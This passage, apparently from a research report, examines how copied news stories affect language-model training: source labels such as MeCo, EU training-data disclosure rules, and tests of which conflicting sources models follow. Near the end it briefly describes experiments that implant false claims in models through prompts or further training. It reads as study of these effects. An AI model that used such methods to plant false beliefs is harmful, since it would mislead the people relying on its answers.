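Of the invented agency story's 40 pages, 24 carry exactly the same full text. Leaving out the five portals, a rater might label the 13 pages from the agency and local newspapers reliable and the six from scraper sites unreliable, which gives identical text contradictory labels. A detector that reads only the text must give all 19 pages the same answer, so it can match at most 13 of the labels, or 68%.

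Deduplication removes the contradiction but can leave the wrong label. If the builder keeps one of the 19 pages at random, there is a 32% chance that it comes from a scraper site, in which case the agency's story counts as unreliable. The KRON page has the opposite problem, because a good rating for the station would make a Global Times article count as reliable local news.

Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that a publisher's rating may not fit all of its articles, but argue that such labels are still useful for their purpose of measuring how well detectors cope with new topics and publishers. Their argument is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a label that is right on average is less suitable for deciding whether to keep a particular article.

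With a separate field for the originating source, a builder could apply the agency's rating to copied text and the host's rating to the host's own articles. Edited copies contain text from both. On the four partisan pages, 380 words come from the agency and 20 from the host, so applying the agency's rating to the whole page would treat the one sentence the host wrote as equally reliable. The record should therefore mark the passages that differ from the original. The builder can find them by comparing the pages in each duplicate cluster.

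### What the EU requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the official form, which requires developers to name hosts but not authors. They must list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Listing the addresses and sources of individual works is optional.

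If a developer crawled KRON's site and took enough text from it, the list would include the station's domain but would not show that some of the text came from the Global Times. Even the host may be missing, because the list covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or had others crawl for it. Common Crawl snapshots count as public datasets on the form, and the developer gives a name and a link for such a dataset if it is large. For data licensed from publishers, the developer has to confirm only that it has such licences and state the type of content, so an agency that sold its archive to a developer need not be named.

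Developers have so far disclosed less than the form requires. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August, and that month the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39. None listed the domains crawled, and most developers that used Common Crawl did not state which snapshots, so outsiders cannot search the same snapshots for copied text.

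The Commission also recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain. If a news agency asked about its own domain, a developer could truthfully answer "no" even if its corpus contained thousands of copies of the agency's stories from other sites. To determine whether it had used the agency's stories, the developer would need a record of each text's original source or would have to search the corpus for the stories.

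## Training with source labels on the documents

A model gets a record of where each document came from only if the builder puts a source label, usually the web address, in front of the text. Most corpora already store the address, so adding it takes almost no extra work, and several teams have found that it makes training more efficient. It is much less clear whether the labels make models better at judging sources, and nobody seems to have worked out which source to name on a copied story.

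### How the method works

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the effect of a label with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit, a discussion site. Without labels, the model has to infer from the words so far which of the two it is reading, and its prediction is a weighted average:

P(next word | text so far) = sum over sources of P(next word | text so far, source) × P(source | text so far).

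Suppose that at some point in a news story, the correct figure comes next 95% of the time on a reliable site and 60% of the time on a less reliable one. If the text so far is equally likely to have come from either site, the best prediction gives the correct figure a probability of 77.5%. With a source label, the model can instead predict 95% for the reliable site and 60% for the other.

The best-known version is MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested it on models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They started each document with a line giving only its web domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads this line but doesn't have to predict it, because the researchers left it out of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. In preliminary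 tests, including the line in the loss slightly lowered the model's scores.

They labelled documents in this way for the first 90% of training and used unlabelled documents for the last 10%. The unlabelled part is necessary because people's questions don't normally start with a web address. Without it, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained entirely on unlabelled documents. Spreading the unlabelled documents evenly through training raised the average to 56.4%, and saving them for the end raised it to 56.7%.

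The MeCo model reached an average of 56.7% after 160 billion tokens, while ordinary training needed 240 billion to match it, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. They also helped at the other three model sizes and on two other corpora. But Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting. Scores rose on seven tests and fell on three, and most of the one-point average gain came from two tests, one on elementary science and one on common misconceptions.

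At least one large released model has used source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company StepFun on a model with 196 billion parameters, describes labels that give each document's type, language, subject area and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict the labels as well as the text. StepFun then removed the labels from the loss, assuming the model had learned to use them. Its description of the labels doesn't compare the model with one trained without them, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

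### Random strings worked as well as real addresses

Gao and colleagues also varied what the label contained:

| Label | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Ending of the domain only, such as "org" | 56.2% |
| Domain for the most common 0.2% of addresses, "unknown" for the rest | 56.4% |
| Short topic description written by another model | 56.6% |
| Domain | 56.7% |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7% |
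| Full address | 56.8% |

The model did just as well when random strings replaced the site names. Every page from Wikipedia, for example, got the same string, which appeared nowhere else, so the model could not connect it with anything it had read about Wikipedia. The gain therefore seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together, not from what the names mean. Grouping by topic worked about as well as grouping by site, although writing the topic descriptions took nearly as much computing as training the model.

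A model could still learn from such groups which sites are reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used random strings as tags, and models learned to treat the tags differently. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to prioritise documents from useful groups, or may just organise the corpus better without learning anything about quality. Their scores are consistent with both explanations.

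Readable names do matter to anyone who wants to choose an address when using the model. On a test of common-sense questions without worked examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with that of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped. The model had presumably never seen that site, so it must have relied on the words in the name, which would be impossible with random strings. Part of the effect may come from format, since a trivia site's pages look like a quiz. Wikipedia's address also made the model much less likely to produce toxic text.

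### What counted as a useful source in the first experiments

The proposal to label web pages by domain came from an experiment on artificial data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on biographies of invented people and measured how much knowledge the models stored per parameter. They then added biographies of another 100 million people as filler, until the filler made up seven eighths of the text. Each of these people appeared so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. When the models saw each of the original biographies 100 times, the filler reduced the stored knowledge by up to a factor of 20.

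Adding one special token before every useful biography reduced this loss to a factor of two. With the token and 300 exposures, the models stored as much as they had after 100 exposures without any filler. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that adding domain names to all documents would let a model identify knowledge-rich sites by itself.

The filler was as true as the useful text, however. It contained the same kind of facts about different people, and was useless only because those facts hardly ever came up again. The token therefore identified text that was worth memorising rather than text that was accurate. A widely copied news story also comes up repeatedly, whoever hosts it. If models use labels as they did in this experiment, a scraper site full of agency stories could acquire a label that indicates text worth memorising, and the model might then memorise the site's own articles more readily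 too, though nobody has tested this.

In another version, the filler repeated biographies of just 1,000 people, and it did not reduce how much useful knowledge the model learned. Large numbers of copies may therefore do little to stop a model from learning other facts.

### Why later studies seem to disagree

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared three kinds of label: the full web address, a score for educational quality, and a category for topic and format. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Only the address sped up training. With it, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match the average test score of a model trained without labels on all 100 billion.

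Six months later, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reported the same saving from a finer quality score. The main difference between the labels that helped and those that didn't was how finely they divided the corpus. The original quality score had only three values in this corpus (3, 4 and 5), while the new one ran from 25 to 50. Similarly, 576 fixed categories for topic and format had not helped, but open-ended descriptions let a model match the ordinary one with 80 billion tokens. In the MeCo results, too, "org" helped less than the domain, and free-form topic descriptions helped almost as much as the domain. The only advantages of addresses are therefore that they divide the web finely and need no extra labelling.

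*Beyond URLs* also gives a reason to doubt that information about the site accounts for all of the gain:

| Label in front of each document | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Path after the domain only | 46.9% |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | 47.1% |
| Domain only | 47.2% |
| Full address | 47.7% |

The blank tokens carried no information about the documents, yet they were nearly as useful as the domain. The model apparently learned to use them for its own estimate of quality, since it used them differently for good and bad documents. The differences in usefulness are small, but the researchers averaged three training runs for each type of label that beat ordinary training.

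The path is the part of the address after the domain, and on news sites it often repeats the headline. Fan and colleagues think it works as a short summary of the page. A full address therefore gives the model information about the content as well as the publisher. A builder who mainly wants the model to learn about publishers should probably use the domain alone, even if the model then needs more training data than it would with full addresses.

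The researchers also tried putting labels at the end of documents, where the model had to predict them. Topic descriptions and coarse quality scores reduced the training data needed by up to 20%, but web addresses hardly helped. Labels at the end also seem less suited to teaching a model which texts to believe, judging by the experiments with random tags and invented newspapers.

The studies disagree more seriously about MeCo. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, labelling a random 90% of documents raised the average from 46.7% to 47.8%. MeCo's schedule, which puts the unlabelled documents at the end, left it at 46.7%. Fan and colleagues mention differences in data, models and testing software as possible reasons for the disagreement. The evidence for labels is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular schedule.

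### When labels make a model worse

In the same study, the address labels helped only when each test question followed five worked examples. Without examples, the labelled model scored 46.9% and the ordinary one 46.7%. The main MeCo results also used five examples, so they are consistent with this finding.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues offer an explanation based on artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). They generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, each with five levels and one of two sets of rules at each level. Labels identified the rules that had produced a string. Half of the training strings had labels, and the rest had blanks instead. The researchers then gave the models the start of a new string, without labels, and checked whether they completed it grammatically.

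| Symbols given | Trained without labels | Labels for three levels | Labels for all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

With only five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely. A model trained with labels is trained less on estimating P(source | text so far) in the formula above, because the label usually supplies the answer, so it does badly when it has neither a label nor enough text. With longer strings, it can identify the grammar and sometimes does slightly better than the ordinary model.

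Such a complete failure seems unlikely on real text, since without worked examples the address-trained model did no worse than the ordinary one. But a milder version could matter when a person quotes one sentence from a news story and asks whether it is true, because a model trained with labels might be worse at recognising what kind of site the sentence came from. Labels seem to help when the model has more text. After up to 100 tokens of a Guardian article, which of 13 journalists had written it could be predicted more accurately from the internal representations of Fan and colleagues' address-trained model than from those of the ordinary model.

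### Labels on news articles

The study closest to the problem of copied news is Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*. They trained models with 500 million to 3 billion parameters on English-language news from many countries. They trained some models with the web address, country and continent in front of each article, and others on the same articles without these labels.

The researchers tested whether a model would change its answer when the country changed. They used 1,700 pairs of questions with identical wording but right answers that depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. All the models received the country in the prompt and differed only in whether they had trained with source labels.

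| Parameters | Correct switches, trained without labels | Correct switches, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the benefit of keeping such information as "modest but consistent", which seems fair. Model size clearly mattered much more. Accuracy on individual questions, without requiring a correct switch, was 6.7 points higher in the smaller model and 9.2 points higher in the larger one than in models that had neither labels in training nor the country in the prompt. Because both of these differed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training labels.

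The labels also helped models predict unseen news text, and the web address alone provided most of this benefit. Addresses often contain a country code such as ".jp", so their meaning may have mattered here, though it did not for MeCo. Comparing them with random strings would have helped test this. When the researchers left out one continent's articles at a time, no label made up for the missing text. By the same logic, labels could not replace the text of newspapers that have opted out of crawling.

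The experiment shows that a model can learn to associate facts with places. It does not test reliability, because each answer in a pair is correct for its own country.

### Faster training is not better judgement

Most of the tests in these studies cover school science, common sense and general knowledge. A model could score higher on them by learning more from each document, without getting better at choosing between careful and careless sources.

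TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, comes somewhat closer. The MeCo model scored 38.5% on it and the ordinary model 35.2%. But ordinary training with either 50% more data or more strictly selected data raised the score to 37.8%, so most of the improvement was possible without labels.

Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, make a stronger claim. They gave the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model further training with labels that described each document's type of source, type of content and how quickly it would go out of date. They then asked the TruthfulQA questions with different labels in front:

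| Source in the label | Content | Stability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal social media account | Opinion | Ephemeral | 34.8% |
| 4chan | Opinion | Ephemeral | 35.1% |
| No label | | | 36.6% |
| Official documents | Instructional | Long-term | 37.9% |
| Official page of questions and answers | Instructional | Long-term | 40.4% |

They conclude that the model had learned how types of source relate to accuracy. That may be right, but the labels changed all three descriptions at once, so an instruction to avoid opinion could have had the same effect. The best label also describes a page of questions and answers, which is the format of the test. Leaving the source out of the labels during training lowered the average over ten tests only from 53.48% to 53.43%, but those tests used no labels in the questions. Changing only the source in the prompt would be an easy way to measure its effect.

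Even a model that responds strongly to source labels may use them badly. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) reports that training a fact-checking system with rewards can make it rely more on source labels, even when the rewards don't refer to them. The researchers argue that changing only the label should affect the system's confidence and whether it searches further, but not its verdict. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) also found that models able to rank sources correctly still repeated claims from the worst of them.

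None of these labelling experiments required a model to choose between conflicting reports from publishers with different records for accuracy. The results justify using labels to train with less data, but they are weak evidence that models learn from labels which sources to believe.

### Which source to name on a copied story

MeCo and the other studies that use web addresses label each page with its own address, which identifies its host. For a copied story, a builder could instead label the page with the original source, or with both the host and the original source. No experiment seems to have compared these options, so the discussion below is inference from the results above and the invented figures used earlier.

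| Label on a scraper's copy of an agency story | What the model could learn | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Host | What a typical page on each site is like | Weak sites get credit for copied text |
| Originating source | How accurate each writer or agency is | The builder must identify the source correctly |
| Both | That accuracy depends on who wrote the text | Each combination is rarer, and two labels may interfere |

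Labelling by host could make the effects of copying worse. In the invented example, 24 pages contain the agency's full, unaltered story, so the same 400 words would appear after 24 different addresses. Without labels, the model often can't identify a page's host, which limits the errors it can learn about that host. Labels let it learn each host's mixed record, such as the 84.5% accuracy calculated earlier for a weak site that mostly republishes a strong one.

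Deduplication helps here, but if the builder keeps a random copy, the agency's words may still appear after a scraper's address.

With labels for the originating source, the agency's name would come before its story on every host. The weak site's label would come only before its own articles, and the full gap of 35 points between it and the strong site would return. This depends on how many copies the builder can trace to their source. Copies that the builder misses keep the host's label, so the calculation is the same as for copies that survive deduplication:

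| Share of the weak site's copies traced to their source | Accuracy of text with the weak site's label | Gap to the strong site |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 10.5 points |
| 50% | 78.8% | 16.2 points |
| 80% | 71.1% | 23.9 points |
| 95% | 63.7% | 31.3 points |
| 100% | 60.0% | 35.0 points |

A builder who traces 80% of the copies still loses about a third of the gap. Crediting a source with text it didn't write may do more harm than missing a copy. If the four partisan pages carried the agency's label, the model would learn their false sentence as the agency's own. It would be safer to leave the label off any page with a doubtful origin or altered text. The tested methods all work with some unlabelled text, and in the MeCo comparison, marking all but the most common addresses as "unknown" preserved most of the gain.

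Naming the originating source doesn't reduce repetition, so the agency's story would still appear 36 times, 12 of them cut to half length, unless the builder also removed duplicates. Naming the originating source also discards information about the host, such as which stories its editors choose to republish.

A label could also identify the story itself. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, give each document its own identifier so that the trained model can cite the document behind an answer. A story with 40 copies would then have 40 identifiers. Giving all unaltered copies one shared identifier would avoid this, and might make the model less likely to cite several copies as if they confirmed one another.

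Labeling each document with both its host and its originating source would keep the most information. The model could learn that the weak site is right 95% of the time when it copies the strong site and 60% of the time when it writes its own articles. But the evidence on combined labels is not encouraging. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, adding a quality score to the address lowered the average from 47.8% to 46.1%. In *Beyond URLs*, combining the address with a finer quality score helped early in training, but the final result was about the same as with no label. In *MAPLE*, adding the country to the address changed little.

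The labels in these combinations mostly gave overlapping information about the document. The host and the original source differ when text is copied, so a second label might be more useful there. Anyone who trains with both labels should sometimes omit one, so that the model also learns to work with either alone.

Until somebody tests this, the most reasonable choice seems to be to deduplicate the corpus and give each document a single label for its originating source. Articles the host wrote itself would carry the host's address, and documents of unclear origin would have no label. This stays close to the designs that have worked, which use one label per document.

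A first test could be as small as the further training for *KoCo*, which covered eight billion tokens and took about two days on four graphics cards. Researchers could train separate models with host labels, source labels, both and neither, using news articles whose origin they know. They could then train each model on new, conflicting claims from the weak and strong sites and ask about those claims without any label in the question. If source labels improve judgement, the model trained with only source labels should favour the strong site's claims more often than the model trained with only host labels.

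## Testing which sources a model follows when they conflict

Builders need separate tests to find out whether a model follows careful sources over careless ones, because the usual benchmarks don't measure this. The easiest test is to put conflicting documents in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and see which one the answer follows. Many AI systems similarly search the web and put the pages they find in the prompt. But this test doesn't show which sources influenced the model during training. To find that out, researchers would have to train a model on new claims and then question it without any documents in the prompt.

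### Invented facts from invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of the source, they took 373 fictional people, organisations, events and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or headquarters location, to an equally plausible alternative. This produced 7,440 conflicting pairs, which they presented as plain tables so that neither version had a more convincing writing style.

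They also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users. Each newspaper's name combined a common pattern, such as "The ... Herald", with a fictional place. The models had no information about any source's record, so they could respond only to its type.

Each question had two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, first without sources and then with them. The score for a pair is

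source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 52% without sources. With table A credited to a government agency and table B to a social media user, the probability rises to 64%. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives a score of 12 points in the agency's favour and removes any preference for the answer itself. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because a table's position can affect the answer.

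All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second, above people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The number was the same when models could also answer that the question was impossible to settle. Most models rarely chose that option, even though they could not tell from the tables which version was right.

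Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. If this preference carries over to real websites, models could favour a popular portal over a small but careful local newspaper.

Neither answer was true, so these preferences are not evidence of good judgement. A general preference for government sources would help with official statistics, but it would also favour the scripted articles that Chinese newspapers publish if those articles carried an official name.

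### Repetition outweighs the source

The researchers then tested whether repetition could make models favour social media over government. The government's table appeared once in every test, while the social media version appeared in three different ways:

| Social media version | Average shift in the score | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
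| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

When one user posted the same table twice, the second copy shifted the score by 30.0 points, even though it added no evidence. That is almost nine tenths of the effect of two tables from different users. Adding a second user's name without a second copy of the text had a much smaller effect. The models therefore responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many sources supported it. The first test alone could not have shown this, because it increased the number of copies and the number of sources together.

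None of the three tests includes agreement between independent sources. Two reporters who each found out where a company has its headquarters would normally word it differently. Researchers could add a test in which two users give the same fact in their own words, and another in which a note explains that one user copied the other. If a model shifts equally far in both, it isn't distinguishing copies from separate reports. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar design, in which researchers vary a source's date, its independence and the instructions without changing the possible answers. They would then count how often the model switches when it should and how often it does so when it shouldn't.

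Repetition had less effect when the table shown only once named a source than when neither table did, but most models still favored the repeated table without a source.

In the invented example of an agency story on 40 pages, a search tool might return the agency's page and two partisan ones. The false sentence would then appear twice and the agency's sentence once, and these results suggest that many models would follow the false one. Removing copies before they reach the model would help, but Schuster and colleagues note that this is much harder in a real search system than in their test. They also tested only two copies, so it is unclear how the effect grows with five or twenty.

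Repetition affects models differently. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) instructed four models to act as social media users. Each model read five short feeds that all included the same statement, then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. Repetition specifically raised Gemma-3-4B's truth ratings, but it raised all of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings, as if the model favoured anything familiar. Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings rose slightly, and GPT-5-nano's did not change.

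The first three of these models were also among the 13 in the test with tables. The GPT-5-nano result is a reason not to assume that commercial models share the bias of open ones. But the experiment compared statements the model had seen five times with statements it had never seen, and none had a rival version, so it doesn't show what GPT-5-nano would do when two sources disagree.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tested six research agents, which search the web and write reports. According to *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), those agents favoured evidence that they found early or repeatedly.

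### Instructions and further training

To reduce this bias, Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the bias, and worked better when one user repeated a table than when two users posted it. In most cases, however, it did not fully restore the models' original preference for government sources.

The researchers then tried further training on Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models. They showed two conflicting tables to an unchanged copy of the model, and showed the same tables, with one repeated, to the copy being trained. Training penalised the trained copy when its probabilities differed from those of the unchanged copy. A smaller penalty discouraged it from changing its answers when the prompt contained no repetition. The training examples used newspapers and people as sources, while the test used government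 agencies and social media users.

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government and social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. Before training, Gemma's preference for government sources over social media was 3.4 points, about a tenth of the effect of repetition, so one extra copy reversed it.

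The remedy also worked for kinds of source absent from the training, which suggests that the model learned something general about repetition. But the "after" figures combine the training with an instruction to consider credibility, so they don't show how much the training achieved alone. The researchers tested the remedy on only one model, with short tables and multiple-choice answers, and don't know whether it would work on ordinary documents.

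The trained model also gave less weight to a second table from a different user. This is right for a copied story but could be wrong for two independent reports that happen to look alike, such as two observatories' records of the same earthquake. The training also doesn't correct errors a model has already learned from repeated text in its pretraining corpus.

### Why ranking sources correctly is not enough

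Asking a model directly which of two sources is more credible does not reliably show which source's claims it will follow, though it is a quicker test. Schuster and colleagues compared models' answers to this question with their choices between conflicting claims in 195 combinations of model and source types. In 139 of them, the direct question produced a significantly stronger preference in the same direction, but in 38 it produced a significant preference in the opposite direction.

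Ahdritz and Kleiman found a similar gap in 2025 with the SMeL Test, which has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer to a question, and the model should reply that it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document contradict each other, and the model should follow the reliable one. In the third, the model writes a summary from both and should leave out anything that appears only in the unreliable document. Every prompt contained irrelevant web pages and a warning to disregard untrustworthy sources.

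Most of the documents were artificial. GPT-4o wrote them about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, in the style of sites that ranged from Encyclopaedia Britannica to the forum 4chan, and each one carried a web address. These are the error rates with 4chan as the unreliable source and The New York Times as the reliable one:

| Model | Answered from 4chan alone | Did not follow The Times | Used 4chan in a summary |
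|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 24.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 3.0% | 54.3% |

Results depend on the task as much as on the model. OpenAI's o3 was the best at choosing between contradictory answers but the worst at keeping 4chan's material out of a summary. A developer who used only the summary task would get much too favourable an impression. The contradiction task is perhaps too strict, since it counted any answer except "I don't know" as an error, apparently even one that warned the reader about the source.

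All the models could identify the better sources when asked directly. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled a piece of fan fiction as not a factual source, but then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

Error rates were higher with real news. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same subjects from unreliable sites, and inserted a contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the artificial documents. One likely reason is that both articles in a pair were written like news, so the models had fewer stylistic clues to reliability. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate rose from 9.3% to 24.0%, but the model declined to answer 22% of the time, so it rarely repeated the unreliable version.

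Newer models have replaced all of these, but tests from 2026 still find problems. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* tested 13 models, including GPT-5, with the names of 132 real news sites. The researchers asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that one of the sites gave a different figure, and measured how far the model changed its answer. When two sites differed in reliability, the more reliable one caused the larger change only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, but both effects were tiny.

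The researchers then asked each model to rate the site before it reconsidered its answer. The size of the change correlated at 0.46 with the model's own rating of the site, but at only 0.09 with the external rating. The models' ratings were therefore only partly right, and the models only partly used them. Asking for the rating first improved the result slightly and is easy to do.

This test may underestimate how much models use reliability. Four of the five kinds of claim were wrong by a factor of two or three, and a model that knows the right figure should ignore such a claim whichever site makes it. Models respond to reliability when the prompt states it directly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) told models what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly, and the models followed the source more often when the percentage was higher. A search system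 could therefore show the model a reliability rating beside each page, though a rating of the host site would still be misleading for text copied from elsewhere.

A model can also avoid the choice by reporting that its sources disagree. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models conflicting passages on 100 topics and asked for short reports. In GPT-5.4-Mini's reports, 51.3% of the claims were supported by some passages and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and mention disagreements reduced this only to 50.2%. The measure may be part of the problem, because it counts a sentence that accurately reports what one source claims as taking a side. It also treats all sources as equally reliable, so it can't show whether a model was right to dismiss one.

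None of these studies tested the strongest current models, so developers who use those models should repeat the tests instead of relying on the published figures.

### Swapping the names on real articles

Real articles differ in content and style as well as source. Researchers can separate these influences by keeping the articles the same and swapping their publishers' names. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects articles on the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each of 12 models had to choose one of the three articles on each event.

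The researchers ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, with the real names shown, and with the names swapped between articles. Most of the larger models chose articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the names. When a right-leaning article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, the models were more likely to choose it. Telling the models not to be biased towards any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. Smaller models were less sensitive to the names.

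A builder could use the same method for copied news, showing a model the agency's story under the names of the agency, a local newspaper and a scraper site, and asking the same questions each time. Any difference in the answers would come from the host's name alone. The builder should use the form of the name that appears in the real documents. In another of Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the full name, but only 53% when given the organisation's handle on the social network X.

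The researchers also checked whether training data could explain the rankings. They searched ten public pretraining corpora and counted the documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards", the quality on which the models had judged the outlets. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high.

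This rules out only the simplest explanation, because the search covered only one phrase and counted a page that accuses an outlet of violating journalistic standards the same as one that praises it. Counting favourable and unfavourable remarks separately would be a better test of reputation.

Some of the preferences may come from later training rather than the pretraining corpus. Khan and colleagues compared two models that started from the same version of Llama but received different later training, and found markedly different preferences. A builder who wants to know the effect of the corpus should therefore also test the base model.

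### What a model believes without the documents

A model can follow a document in its prompt without changing what it has learned. Slocum and colleagues tried to make a model accept a false claim, either with an instruction in the prompt (the most convincing of 20 they tested) or by training it further on documents that supported the claim. Both methods made the model use the claim in related tasks. But when the researchers told the model to rely on common sense, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns, the prompted model often abandoned the claim. The trained model usually kept it, unless the claim was obviously false.

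Developers can also train a model to treat its prompt differently. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained with rewards accepted 74% to 100% of the false claims in a test without mentioning that the claims came from the prompt. The results of a test with documents in the prompt may therefore reflect this later training more than the corpus.

To test what a model absorbs from different sources, researchers could invent several thousand events, each with two versions of one detail, such as the number of people at a conference. They could write short news reports of both versions, credit them to real publishers with good or poor ratings, and continue training a finished model on them. The publisher's name should come in the first sentence, as in the earlier experiments with tags and invented newspapers. The number and type of copies would vary:

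| Better-rated publisher's version | Worse-rated version | What is new in this row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 copies of one report | 5 copies of one report, one publisher | Only the publisher's rating differs |
| 5 copies of one report | 20 copies of one report, one publisher | More copies |
| 5 copies of one report | 20 copies of one report, 20 publishers | More hosts |
| 5 copies of one report | 20 reports in different words, 20 publishers | Apparently separate reporting |
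| 5 copies, no publisher named | 20 copies, no publisher named | Repetition without any source |

Within the first four rows, each row changes one thing from the row before, and the last row can be compared with the second. Afterwards, the researchers would ask the model how many people attended each conference, without showing it any documents or naming a publisher. If they assign the versions to publishers at random, a model with no preference should give the better-rated publisher's version half the time in the first row.

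If repetition works as it does in prompts, the result should change a lot between the first two rows and only a little between the second and third. If the model distinguishes separate reports from copies, the result should change again in the fourth. But it might also change there because varied wording is easier to learn from. To check this, the researchers could add a row with 20 differently worded reports from a single publisher.

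The publishers could come from the 132 sites in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, which places 66 of them in the less reliable group and also divides the sites by popularity. The researchers should compare publishers of similar popularity. Otherwise, they could conclude that a model follows reliable publishers when it actually follows famous ones.

A trial run is needed to choose the number of copies. With too few, the model will learn neither version, and with too many it may learn both so well that the source no longer matters. A maximum of 20 seems a reasonable starting point, given the limit on exact repetition in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*. Paraphrases helped only the larger models in that paper, so a very small model would be a poor choice for the fourth row.

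With 800 events in each row, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 55% to 45%, and the whole table would need 88,000 short reports. Slocum and colleagues mixed their documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, partly to stop the model from bringing up the new claim in unrelated answers. Doing the same would bring the training set to 176,000 documents, a little over twice as many as Slocum and colleagues used for a single claim. A university group could easily afford this.

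The questions should take several forms. In one experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned 11 false answers and gave them to all 55 direct prompts. Yet it gave the true answer to 10 of 11 reversed questions and 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions, and it rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them. Direct questions alone would have suggested that the false claims had fully replaced the true ones in the model.

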